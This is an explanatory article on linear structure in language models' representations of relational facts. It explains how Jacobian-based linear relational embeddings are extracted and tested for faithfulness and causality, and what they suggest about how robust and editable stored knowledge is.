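# Linear structure in language-model representations of relational facts and what it predicts about knowledge robustness

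## What does it mean for a relation to be linear, and for knowledge to be robust?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many facts from the text they train on. Many of these facts are relational, meaning they connect two things, such as a city and its country, a company and its chief executive, or a musician and an instrument. Relational linearity is the degree to which one simple mathematical map, the same for every subject, turns the model's internal representation of the subject into the model's answer. Researchers have found such maps for the capital of a country but not for the chief executive of a company, although models often give the right name.

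A linear representation might be a sign that the model holds the fact firmly, or it might be a geometric feature with no bearing on what happens when someone retrains the model or tries to correct it. Which is true depends a good deal on what "firmly" means.

### From a sentence to a next token

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for linear relations in several language models. Their running example is the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet, which can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The triple for the tuba player Carol Jantsch has the same relation but a different subject and object, so it makes sense to ask whether a single map could take each musician to their instrument.

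Suppose a model receives the words "Miles Davis plays the". It first splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models that appear in much of this research, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. The vector for one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates it by addition:

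new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions in the text, from earlier ones to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a decoding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the model answers correctly, "trumpet" has the highest probability. Researchers usually check only the first token of the object, so "Wash" would count as correct when the object is "Washington".

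The most important hidden state here is at "Davis", the last token of the subject's name. Attention only reaches backwards, so this is the first position with access to the whole name. The subject representation is the hidden state at this position, usually from a middle layer.

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They disabled parts of the computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J to see which ones recall depended on, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly. On their account, the early and middle layers add attributes of the subject to its representation, regardless of which one is needed to complete the prompt. For Miles Davis these would include the trumpet and his birthplace in Alton, Illinois. Information about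 the relation travels to the last position of the prompt. Attention in the later layers then uses this information to pick the matching attribute out of the subject representation.

The evidence for enrichment is fairly direct. Geva and colleagues decoded the subject representation into vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose layer by layer to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

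The subject representation contains the attribute among much other information, so the later layers have to select it. In the cases where attention delivered the answer to the last position, that answer had ranked only around 1,000th, on average, when decoded from the subject representation. To call a relation linear is to claim that, for that relation, one fixed map roughly performs this selection for every subject. Geva and colleagues saw attention deliver the answer in 68% of GPT-2's predictions, and their account does not explain the rest.

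*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this as the canonical picture, but notes later evidence that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) complicates the picture more. It found that in models built on the Qwen architecture, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do, so where enrichment happens seems to depend on the model family.

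Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced 2,000 facts through each of two newer models. Enrichment finished early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, but most facts needed several layers, sometimes with gaps between them. For about 80% of the facts, a second set of layers could also complete the enrichment when the researchers forced the computation through it, though it is unclear whether the model ever uses this second set in normal operation.

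In one experiment, they kept the finished subject representation but replaced the states in the layers before it with those of a different subject. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases. Some of the information the model uses evidently leaves the subject's position before enrichment is complete, so any method that reads a fact from a single hidden state, including a linear map, would miss that part.

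### Translation, affine map and bilinear score

Let s be the subject's vector and o the object's vector. Researchers have proposed several forms for the relation between them, three of which matter here.

The simplest is a translation:

o ≈ s + b

The vector b is the same for every subject, so "capital of" is a fixed step from any country to its capital. The idea became well known through word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) showed that subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gives a vector that can be used to find "smallest". The same arithmetic links France to Paris and Germany to Berlin. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues) introduced TransE, a method for large databases of facts that is based on the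 same principle.

Something similar happens inside language models. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) isolated the vector that an MLP in GPT-2 Medium adds when the model moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they inserted it into nonsense text that primed the model to produce "China", "Beijing" became the top token. Across all the countries they tested, the correct capital became the top token 21% of the time. They found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, as we would expect if the model adds the same vector b for every subject. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, so if adding b to each man's vector gave exactly the vector for "trumpet", their vectors would have to be identical. TransE has the same weakness, according to *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017).

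An affine map gets round this by putting a matrix in front of the subject:

o ≈ W s + b

The matrix W can rotate, stretch and flatten directions in the space. For "plays the instrument", it can discard everything that distinguishes Davis from Armstrong and keep what they share, so both end up at "trumpet". A translation is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. Strictly, a linear map has no b, but researchers also call affine maps "linear". The affine map for one relation is its linear relational embedding, or LRE.

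A bilinear score takes both vectors as input and returns a number:

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Here M is a matrix for the relation, and the score should be high when the fact is true and low when it is false. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, used this form to predict the party of American presidents and vice-presidents. The score for (president, member of, party) was high partly because the president's vector already reflected the vice-president's party. The form is attractive for its algebra. Since sᵀ M o equals oᵀ Mᵀ s, transposing the matrix for "husband" gives a matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, tested for all three forms in small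 models that they trained on invented families, and found that the bilinear form was associated with consistent edits.

The affine and bilinear forms are similar. When the model decodes W s + b into tokens, each token's score is its decoding vector multiplied by W s, plus a constant, which is a bilinear score with an offset (ignoring the rescaling that models apply between layers). The two forms differ in which vector represents o. An LRE approximates the model's output state just before the model produces the object. The bilinear test of Kim and colleagues uses the hidden state of the object's own name, from the same layer as the subject's, so subject and object can swap roles.

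### Paccanaro and Hinton's proposal

Linear relational embeddings predate current language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) set out to build a network that could infer facts it had never seen. They represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, without the added b. They trained the vectors and matrices together until multiplying a subject's vector by a relation's matrix gave a result closer to the right object than to any other concept. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* illustrates the aim with a family. Given that Alberto's father is Pietro and that Pietro's brother is Giovanni, the system should infer that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle.

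Their arithmetic example shows how geometry can do this. Place the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle and let "+3" be a rotation by 108 degrees. The digit 4 sits at 144 degrees, so the rotation takes it to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The same rotation gives the right answer for every other digit, counting past 9 back to 0, including digits whose answers nobody supplied. The trained system learned an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible facts and completed all 90 correctly.

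On a harder problem, with 112 facts about two family trees, Paccanaro and Hinton's method answered correctly when 12 of the facts were withheld from training. It identified Colin's two aunts, although the training facts didn't include who they were. Hinton's 1986 neural network typically made one or two errors with only four facts withheld.

That system was designed to be linear, and its linearity led to generalisation. Linearity isn't built into language models, whose basic training only rewards predicting the next token. Hernandez and colleagues looked for it in models that were already trained, estimating W and b from the models' derivatives. Whether linearity that arises without being designed also comes with generalisation is a separate empirical question.

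### What linearity does not mean

The claim that a relation is linear covers only the computation from the subject representation to the output, for that relation and the subjects to which it applies. The network is still non-linear, because attention and MLPs both contain non-linear steps, and many such steps produce the subject representation. A relation can be more or less linear, and how linear it is depends on the measure.

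A model doesn't need a linear representation to know a fact, if "know" means that it gives the correct object when prompted. In tests by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. But faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the linear map's top token matches the model's, was at most 6% on that relation for every linear method they tried.

A model can also give a wrong answer when an LRE recovers the true one from its representation of the subject. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but an LRE applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

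### Four senses of robust knowledge

That last case already shows why "robust" is a slippery word. The fact about England was present in the model, and a clumsy prompt was enough to keep it from coming out. Knowledge robustness is an umbrella term for four properties:

- Reliable recall: the model gives the correct object when asked for it.
- Usefulness for new learning: further training can build on the fact, for instance when a new task depends on knowing which instrument someone plays.
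- Resistance to overwriting: the fact survives later training on other material, or a deliberate attempt to replace it.
- Consistency after a change: when someone does change the fact, the facts that follow from it change too. This is also known as propagation.

Recall and resistance may not go together. Recall describes the model's answers with its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Resistance describes how an answer holds up when those weights change, so two facts with perfect recall could differ a lot in resistance.

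Consistency is a separate property because it involves other facts. All the models that Kim and colleagues trained recalled every family fact in their training data, but some got fewer than 40% of the withheld facts right, even though those followed from what they had learned. A high robustness score is not always desirable, because a fact that survives accidental damage may also be hard to correct by editing.

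### Changing a model and measuring the result

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data, usually a much smaller set than the original. It can teach the model new facts but also damage old ones. Knowledge editing is more targeted. It changes a chosen fact, normally by altering the model's weights, so that the model answers "piano" when asked what Miles Davis played, for example. Researchers usually check that the edit works on the original prompt and on rephrased versions, and that unrelated facts stay the same. An edit can pass all of these tests and still fail to carry over to related facts, so the model may answer "piano" but still describe Davis as a brass player.

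A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the instrument a person plays, from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information in linearly readable form, although a probe can partly learn the task itself. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving their map from the model without training anything new.

Much of the evidence on linearity and robustness consists of correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A partial correlation measures what remains of that link after removing the part a third quantity accounts for.

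In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured how prominent the model's answer was in a general readout of the subject that used no information about the relation. Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. Relations in which many subjects share the same object might be easier to fit, but the correlation rose slightly, to 0.76, when they controlled for this. Frequency is an obvious factor that could explain a link between linearity and robustness, since a fact that appears often in the training text could be both easier to read linearly and harder to dislodge without either property causing the other.

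## How is the linear map extracted from a model and tested?

Most studies of relational linearity in language models use or adapt a method that Hernandez and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They measured how the model's output responds to small changes in the subject representation, and used that response as the map. They then tested the map by applying it forwards to predict the model's answer and backwards to change that answer.

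### From a slope to a map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject representation, read after some layer, and let o be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which the model decodes into "trumpet". All the computation between the two is a function:

o = F(s, c)

Here c is the rest of the prompt. F includes every attention and MLP step in the remaining layers, so it need not be close to linear.

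The Jacobian extends the idea of slope to functions with many inputs and outputs. Each entry of this matrix, J, is the rate at which one coordinate of o changes as one coordinate of s changes. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so its Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries.

A slope lets us extrapolate. Suppose we know the model's output for one musician, Carol Jantsch, whose representation is s₀. The first-order Taylor approximation then estimates the output for any other musician:

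F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J (s − s₀)

The estimate starts from the output for Jantsch and adds the change that the slope at s₀ predicts for a move from s₀ to s. Multiplying this out gives the affine form W s + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀, c) − J s₀. If F were strongly curved, the estimate would be good only close to s₀. The hypothesis is that, for some relations, F is close enough to linear that one slope works for every subject.

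Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight subjects instead of relying on one:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ]

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven facts as examples, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" and "Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis". Starting with examples, called few-shot prompting, makes the model more likely to continue with a sport than with some other plausible word. The researchers repeated the procedure 24 times for each relation with different random sets of eight facts.

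Eight was the largest number that fit on one of their graphics cards, and for most relations the scores began to level off at about five. The wording of the prompt also made little difference, with faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87 across four ways of asking for a country's capital.

They used only facts that the model already got right, which for GPT-J meant 4,652 of the 9,696 in their 26 factual relations. This filter may not matter much for fitting the map. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted maps on examples that OLMo-7B, an open model, had answered wrongly, and these worked about as well as maps fitted on correct ones. Apparently the derivatives reflect how the model handles the relation in general, even when its answer for a particular subject is wrong.

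For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues tried reading s at different layers and kept the layer with the best causality score. In GPT-J, the chosen layers ranged from the embedding, before the first layer, to layer 11 of 28. It was layer 3 for capitals and layer 9 for instruments.

### Why the slope comes out too small

The averaged W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by moving in small steps from one subject's representation to another's and adding up F's slope along the way. The real change was about 2.5 times what W predicted for athletes and their sports, and about 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. So F must be flatter around the subjects than between them.

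They also point to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before the network uses it. A change in a vector's length therefore doesn't reach the output, so a Jacobian may give the right direction for a change but the wrong size.

Their remedy is to multiply the slope by a constant, β:

LRE(s) = β W s + b

Each model has one β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. Raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased average faithfulness across the relations from 0.43 to 0.59. At β = 0, the map returns the same token for every subject, but it still matched the model in 17% of cases on average because some answers are so common.

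In this original form, β multiplies W s and leaves b alone. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, write it the same way. Rohweder and colleagues also rescale the part of b that depends on the slope:

b_β = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − β Jᵢ sᵢ]

Their version starts from the average output for the eight reference subjects and multiplies only a new subject's difference from them by β. The two versions differ by a constant vector, (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢ sᵢ, which can change which token ranks first. The formulas here follow the original convention, in which b is not scaled.

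Studies also differ in how they choose β. Rohweder and colleagues selected it separately for each relation and describe this as the original protocol, although Hernandez and colleagues fixed it once per model. Merullo and colleagues also used one β per relation, to avoid disadvantaging particular relations. Choosing β for each relation can only improve the fit, so faithfulness scores from these two studies aren't strictly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.

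### Faithfulness: does the map predict the model's answer?

Let D be the decoding step that turns a final hidden state into a score for every token, and let "top" mean the token with the highest score. For a subject that played no part in fitting the map, the LRE succeeds if

top D(LRE(s)) = top D(F(s, c))

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which this holds. The full model on the right uses the whole prompt and all its layers, while the LRE on the left uses only the subject's vector and one affine map.

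The original tests kept only examples the model answered correctly, so the model's answer was also the true one. This isn't the case in every study. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the eight-example Jacobian procedure to the same 47 relations and reports a mean faithfulness of 0.41. It scored the map against the true object, so the figure depends on both how well the map imitates the model and how much the model knows.

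The faithfulness and causality metrics use only the first token of the answer. This is harmless when every object in a relation starts with a different token, as in 26 of the original 47 relations. But many university names begin with "University of", so a map can score well on universities by predicting "University" without identifying any of them. The 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, and the 968 names of fathers have only 400.

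Rohweder and colleagues found a more extreme case in OLMo 3 7B, a newer open model. Two relations, presidents' birth years and election years, initially had perfect faithfulness. The model's tokenizer put a bare space before each year, so the model and the map matched because both produced a space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

### Causality: can the map change the answer?

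A map might predict the model's answers well without capturing anything the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted the map to compute an edit to a subject representation, then checked whether the edit changed the model's answer as intended.

Suppose the model says "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. Call their representations s and s′, and the model's final hidden states o and o′. If the map is accurate, then o = β W s + b and o′ = β W s′ + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves

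s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

In practice an edit of this size was too weak, so they dropped the factor 1/β, which makes the edit 2.25 times as long in GPT-J:

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

They then ran the prompt about Miles Davis, replaced s with s + Δs at the chosen layer, and computed the remaining layers as usual. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top token. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

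Inverting W in full would amplify noise. Singular value decomposition splits the action of a matrix into separate directions, each with its own stretching factor, or singular value. If W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.001, then W⁻¹ multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1,000, so any noise in the second direction would overwhelm the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the largest singular values and dropped the rest, which gives a low-rank pseudoinverse, W†. The number they kept, the rank, ranged from 17 to 243 out of 4,096 in GPT-J, depending on the relation. Causality and faithfulness both rose with rank up to a point, beyond which causality fell as noisy directions were added and faithfulness stayed level.

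The size of the edit is still a practical choice. David Chanin's Python library *linear-relational* uses a closely related inversion, W†(o − b), to compute a vector for each possible answer. To make a model place Shanghai in France, its example subtracts the vector for China, adds the one for France, and multiplies the edit by 3 at a single layer. If the edit covers every layer, the multiplier is 0.1 instead, so that the edit doesn't overwhelm the other information in the hidden states.

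### An example with two coordinates

Imagine a model whose hidden states have only two coordinates. The first is the score for "trumpet", the second is the score for "guitar", and the larger one wins. Averaging over some reference musicians has given

W = 0.4 × the identity matrix

b = (0.3, 0.8)

This W shortens every vector to 0.4 of its length without changing its direction. We also assume that the reference musicians' representations average to zero, so both conventions for b agree. b is then the average output for those musicians, which leans towards guitar.

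Now take a trumpeter with s = (1, 0), for whom the model answers "trumpet". The map gives

β = 1: 0.4 × (1, 0) + (0.3, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.8), so guitar

β = 2.25: 0.9 × (1, 0) + (0.3, 0.8) = (1.2, 0.8), so trumpet

With the uncorrected slope, the information specific to this musician is too weak to outweigh the general tendency to predict guitar, so the map's prediction differs from the model's. The steeper slope makes the two predictions match.

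To change the answer, pick a guitarist with s′ = (0, 1) and run the map backwards with β = 1. The map sends s to (0.7, 0.8) and s′ to (0.3, 1.2), so

o′ − o = (−0.4, 0.4)

Δs = 2.5 × (−0.4, 0.4) = (−1, 1)

s + Δs = (0, 1)

The trumpeter's edited representation now equals the guitarist's. If the model behaves like the steeper map, its output moves from (1.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.7) and its answer changes from trumpet to guitar.

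In a real test, o and o′ come from the model, not from the map. Here their difference would be (−0.9, 0.9), and the same formula would give an edit of (−2.25, 2.25). This edit points in the same direction but overshoots the guitarist by a factor of β, the extra strength Hernandez and colleagues found they needed.

### Would a simpler map do as well?

Hernandez and colleagues compared the faithfulness of their map with four alternatives:

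- Identity: decode the subject representation directly, with no map.
- Translation: add the average difference between o and s, as in word-vector arithmetic.
- Regression: fit an affine map to eight pairs of s and o, without using derivatives.
- Raw embedding: apply the LRE to the subject's vector before the first layer.

In GPT-J, the Jacobian-based map was the most faithful for all four types of relation in the dataset: factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias-related. The poor result for raw embeddings suggests that the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject. The map did about as well on representations from prompts that contained only the subject, so it doesn't need few-shot examples to have primed the subject representation with the relation.

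The Jacobian's advantage over regression is less informative because eight pairs of vectors can't determine 17 million coefficients, whereas each Jacobian supplies a derivative for every one. The Jacobian is therefore efficient when there are few examples, but a trained map might still do well with more data. Valer and colleagues, who train a probe on the model's output probabilities, call the Jacobian approximation crude. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit their linear map by regression on three-quarters of each relation's facts. They caution that establishing a causal mechanism would still require tests that intervene on the model.

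Hernandez and colleagues concluded from the baselines that the map needs both W and b. But identity and translation both leave out W, so their failure is little evidence that b is needed. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tested W without b in GPT-J and Llama-7B and found that it did nearly as well as the full map for morphology (changes in the form of a word).

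For some factual relations, the constant term b matters much more. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and fitted one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map got 12 of the 22 capitals right. It still got 12 right when they kept its b but replaced the part that depends on the country with that part of the largest-city map. b alone got none right. In this case, it seems that b largely determines which kind of city to name and the other part identifies the country.

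The causality tests compared the LRE edit with three other interventions. The most direct way to make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist is to replace his representation with that of Cat Stevens, and this substitution serves as an upper bound. The LRE edit closely matched it across layers for the plotted relations. Two cruder interventions, which inserted the final hidden state for the new answer or that answer's decoding vector at the subject's position, behaved differently, so the edit doesn't work by simply replacing the subject's representation with one of the answer.

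### How well the two scores agree

Across relations, faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B, so maps that predict the model's answers well also tend to be good at changing them. However, the GPT-J figure depends on two choices.

Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the faithfulness and causality scores agree as closely as possible. Only faithfulness depends on β. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.58 at β = 1, but it stayed above 0.7 for every value they tried from 1.5 to 5, so the agreement doesn't depend on one particular value.

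They also chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality. When they chose them for faithfulness instead, the correlation dropped to 0.74. They attribute the drop to leakage. The edit replaces a single hidden state, but the earlier layers have already processed the original subject, and attention can carry that information to the end of the prompt. More has leaked by later layers, so causality can fall at layers where the map is still faithful. The failures that Hochman and colleagues saw in LLaMA when they swapped the states before the finished subject representation fit this explanation.

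Leakage may also help explain why studies choose different layers. Rohweder and colleagues selected layers for faithfulness, and in OLMo 3 7B the most common best layer was 17, about halfway through the model. Hernandez and colleagues selected for causality in GPT-J and never chose a layer beyond 11. The models also differ, so this comparison can't show whether leakage contributed to the difference in layers.

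Causality averaged 0.81 in GPT-J and was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. Even for chief executives, causality was 0.31, compared with 0.06 for faithfulness. This may be partly because causality is an easier test. The edit starts from the model's own final states for both answers, so W only has to supply a direction from one to the other, whereas in the faithfulness test the map has to find the answer among some 50,000 tokens.

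Merullo and colleagues prefer causality for a different reason. Early in training, a model may give the same token for nearly every subject, and a map that always returns that token would be highly faithful without representing the relation.

### Why the map fails in later layers

For "plays the sport of" in GPT-J, the map works better when applied to subject representations from later layers, but only up to a point. One might expect this improvement if the early layers keep adding information to the subject. The relation is linearly decodable from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness drops sharply. Other relations show similar drops.

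Hernandez and colleagues suggest that hidden states serve two purposes. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the state at "Messi" holds information about Lionel Messi, but the model also uses it to predict the next word, "plays". They propose that in the later layers, predicting the next word takes over and the model erases information it no longer needs at that position.

They tested this by removing the words between subject and object, so that the prompt read "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis" and then "Lionel Messi". The next word after "Messi" is then the sport itself, so the two purposes coincide. As they predicted, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers instead of falling.

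The result fits their explanation, but it also fits another. By layer 17, attention may already have copied the sport from "Messi" to the end of the prompt. Later changes at "Messi" would then have little effect on the output, even if the information was still there, so a map built from derivatives would fail. In the shortened prompt, "Messi" is the end of the prompt, so no copying is necessary. Substituting another subject's whole representation also becomes less effective in deep layers, as we would expect if later layers no longer used that position. Under either explanation, a low score at a late layer doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact.

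### What a high causality score means

A high causality score is evidence that the direction found by the map steers the model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues printed a few continuations that suggest the effect can extend beyond the first token. After an edit from Apple to Google, GPT-J completed "Siri was created by" with "Google and it has become a huge success within Google Maps".

However, the edit lasts for only one run, because it changes a hidden state while the model processes the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Running the same prompt again without the edit produces the original answer, that Apple created Siri.

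This makes causality a poor guide to how easily someone could permanently overwrite a fact. Fine-tuning and most knowledge editing change the weights that produce the subject representation or read from it, while the causality test leaves those weights unchanged. Two facts might respond equally well to a change in the hidden state even if one depends on a few weights and the other on many layers that can each supply the answer. The score is also an average over a whole relation, so we can't use it to tell whether the fact about Miles Davis is harder to overwrite than the one about Carol Jantsch.

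## Which relations are linear, and which are not?

Most studies of this question use at least part of a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled for their 2023 paper. It has 47 relations in four categories. Of the 26 factual relations, six come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 20 come from CounterFact, a dataset for testing knowledge editing. The researchers wrote the remaining 21 themselves.

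| Category | Example | Relations | Pairs | GPT-J correct | Faithfulness above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | a company's chief executive | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 7 relations |
| Commonsense | the outside colour of a fruit | 8 | 374 | 219 | 5 relations |
| Linguistic | the past tense of a verb | 6 | 806 | 507 | 4 relations |
| Bias | the gender associated with an occupation | 7 | 213 | 96 | 6 relations |

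The bias relations record stereotypes, so the "correct" answer there is the stereotyped one.

The relations range in size from 19 pairs to 994, with the largest matching people to their mothers. Some of the best-known examples of linearity are among the small ones. The capital relation has only 24 countries, and eight of them go into the prompt as examples, which leaves 16 for the test. GPT-J named all 16 capitals correctly.

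### From 98% to 6%

The most linear relations in GPT-J include the comparative form of an adjective (faithfulness 0.98) and the past tense of a verb (0.95). A country's largest city scores 0.92 and its capital 0.88. The instrument a person plays (0.59) and the position they play in a sport (0.42) are in the middle. Company headquarters score 0.21, a person's mother 0.14, their father 0.07 and a company's chief executive 0.06.

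Hernandez and colleagues published scores for 46 of the relations, and 22 of these are above 0.60. The claim that about half of relations are linear comes from this count. Among factual relations, only seven of 26 score above 0.60: a country's capital, largest city and language, a person's native language, sport and university, and the band a singer leads. Four of these seven have fewer than 25 pairs.

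The chief executive relation is the clearest case of knowledge without a linear map. Hernandez and colleagues tried other layers and other samples of companies, but faithfulness stayed as low. Their main text gives the count of 69 correct chief executives mentioned earlier, while their table of counts gives an average of about 90 out of 298. On either count, the model gives dozens of correct answers that the map can't recover. More correct answers don't seem to raise faithfulness, either. GPT-J named about 206 fathers correctly, and faithfulness for fathers was still only 0.07.

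The relations that linear maps capture worst tend to have people or companies as their answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a linear map to handle. Their result shows that maps estimated from eight examples fail on these relations, but it doesn't rule out every linear map. Lu and colleagues fitted maps by regression on many more pairs and measured the cosine improvement, which is how much closer in direction a map brings subject representations to their object representations. The improvement was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for chief executives, so the fit for chief executives was weaker but still substantial.

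The ranking of relations is similar in other models of the same period. The rank correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. So a relation's score depends partly on the relation and partly on the model.

### The same relations in a newer model

These results come from models released between 2019 and 2023. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement in OLMo 3 7B for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and companies. The extremes barely changed, with faithfulness at 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The three least linear relations in both GPT-J and OLMo were father, mother and chief executive.

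The middle of the ranking changed much more. The country of a landmark rose from 0.36 in GPT-J to 0.80 in OLMo, the maker of a product from 0.31 to 0.68, and the country of a city from 0.44 to 0.89. Ten of the 28 relations were above 0.60 in GPT-J, compared with 17 in OLMo.

The methods differ too much to conclude that newer models are more linear. Besides choosing layers and β differently, as described earlier, Rohweder and colleagues chose them using the same subjects they then scored. Those subjects also included the ones used to fit the map and write the prompt. This hardly matters for fathers, with more than 900 subjects. It matters more for capitals, where 87.5% means 21 of 24 countries, and up to 16 of the 24 had been used in the fitting or the prompt.

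The comparison of capital and largest-city maps described earlier covered 22 countries, including less prominent ones. The capital map recovered seven of nine capitals for countries in the original dataset, but only five of 13 for the added countries. Sometimes it repeated the country's name, as for Kazakhstan, and for Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris. Even the country-capital relation, the standard example of a linear relation, seems to be linear mainly for well-known subjects.

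Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, used trained maps instead of derivatives. They trained an affine map on the subject representation so that its output would point towards the vector the model uses to score the first token of the true answer. They trained on four-fifths of the subjects and tested on the rest. They did this in five models, including Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, for relations involving people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages.

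They scored each map by its mean reciprocal rank, an average in which an example counts as 1 when the right token comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. With the best layer for each model, the average was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. They repeated the test in three models on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in Wikidata, using only facts the models knew. The top token was correct 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

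So trained maps show linear structure in a wide range of factual relations in newer models. But a category average of 0.58 for companies could easily include a relation as difficult as that between a company and its chief executive. Ravfogel and colleagues also note that their evidence from real language models is only correlational.

### Word forms, dictionaries and encyclopedias

Linguistic relations are useful for comparison because large, balanced sets of them exist. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four equal groups. Two cover word forms: inflection, such as a noun and its plural, and derivation, such as "happy" and "happiness". The other two cover dictionary relations, such as antonyms, and encyclopedic relations, such as countries and their languages.

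*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, from a student workshop at the 2025 NAACL conference, applied the Jacobian method to BATS. For 14 word-form relations in GPT-J, the full affine map reached 95% faithfulness, and the matrix W without the constant b reached 90%. For the other relations, the full map reached 61% and W alone reached 40%. The map also handled irregular forms, such as "child" to "children" and "woman" to "women".

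Some of these successes are weaker evidence than others. For nouns ending in "-ness", the top token from W was the full noun in only seven cases and just the stem in 35. If the tokenizer splits such a noun into the adjective and "ness", the correct first token is the adjective, so a map can succeed by copying its input. The plurals are better evidence because the map's top token was the complete plural in all 42 cases counted.

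The pattern also extends beyond English, though with lower scores. In Llama-7B, the affine map scored 68% on plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, and W alone scored 56%. For the colours of things, the affine map scored 70%, but W alone scored only 19%. Adding only b to the subject representation scored 45%, so much of the affine map's accuracy on colours seems to come from a constant shift towards colour words.

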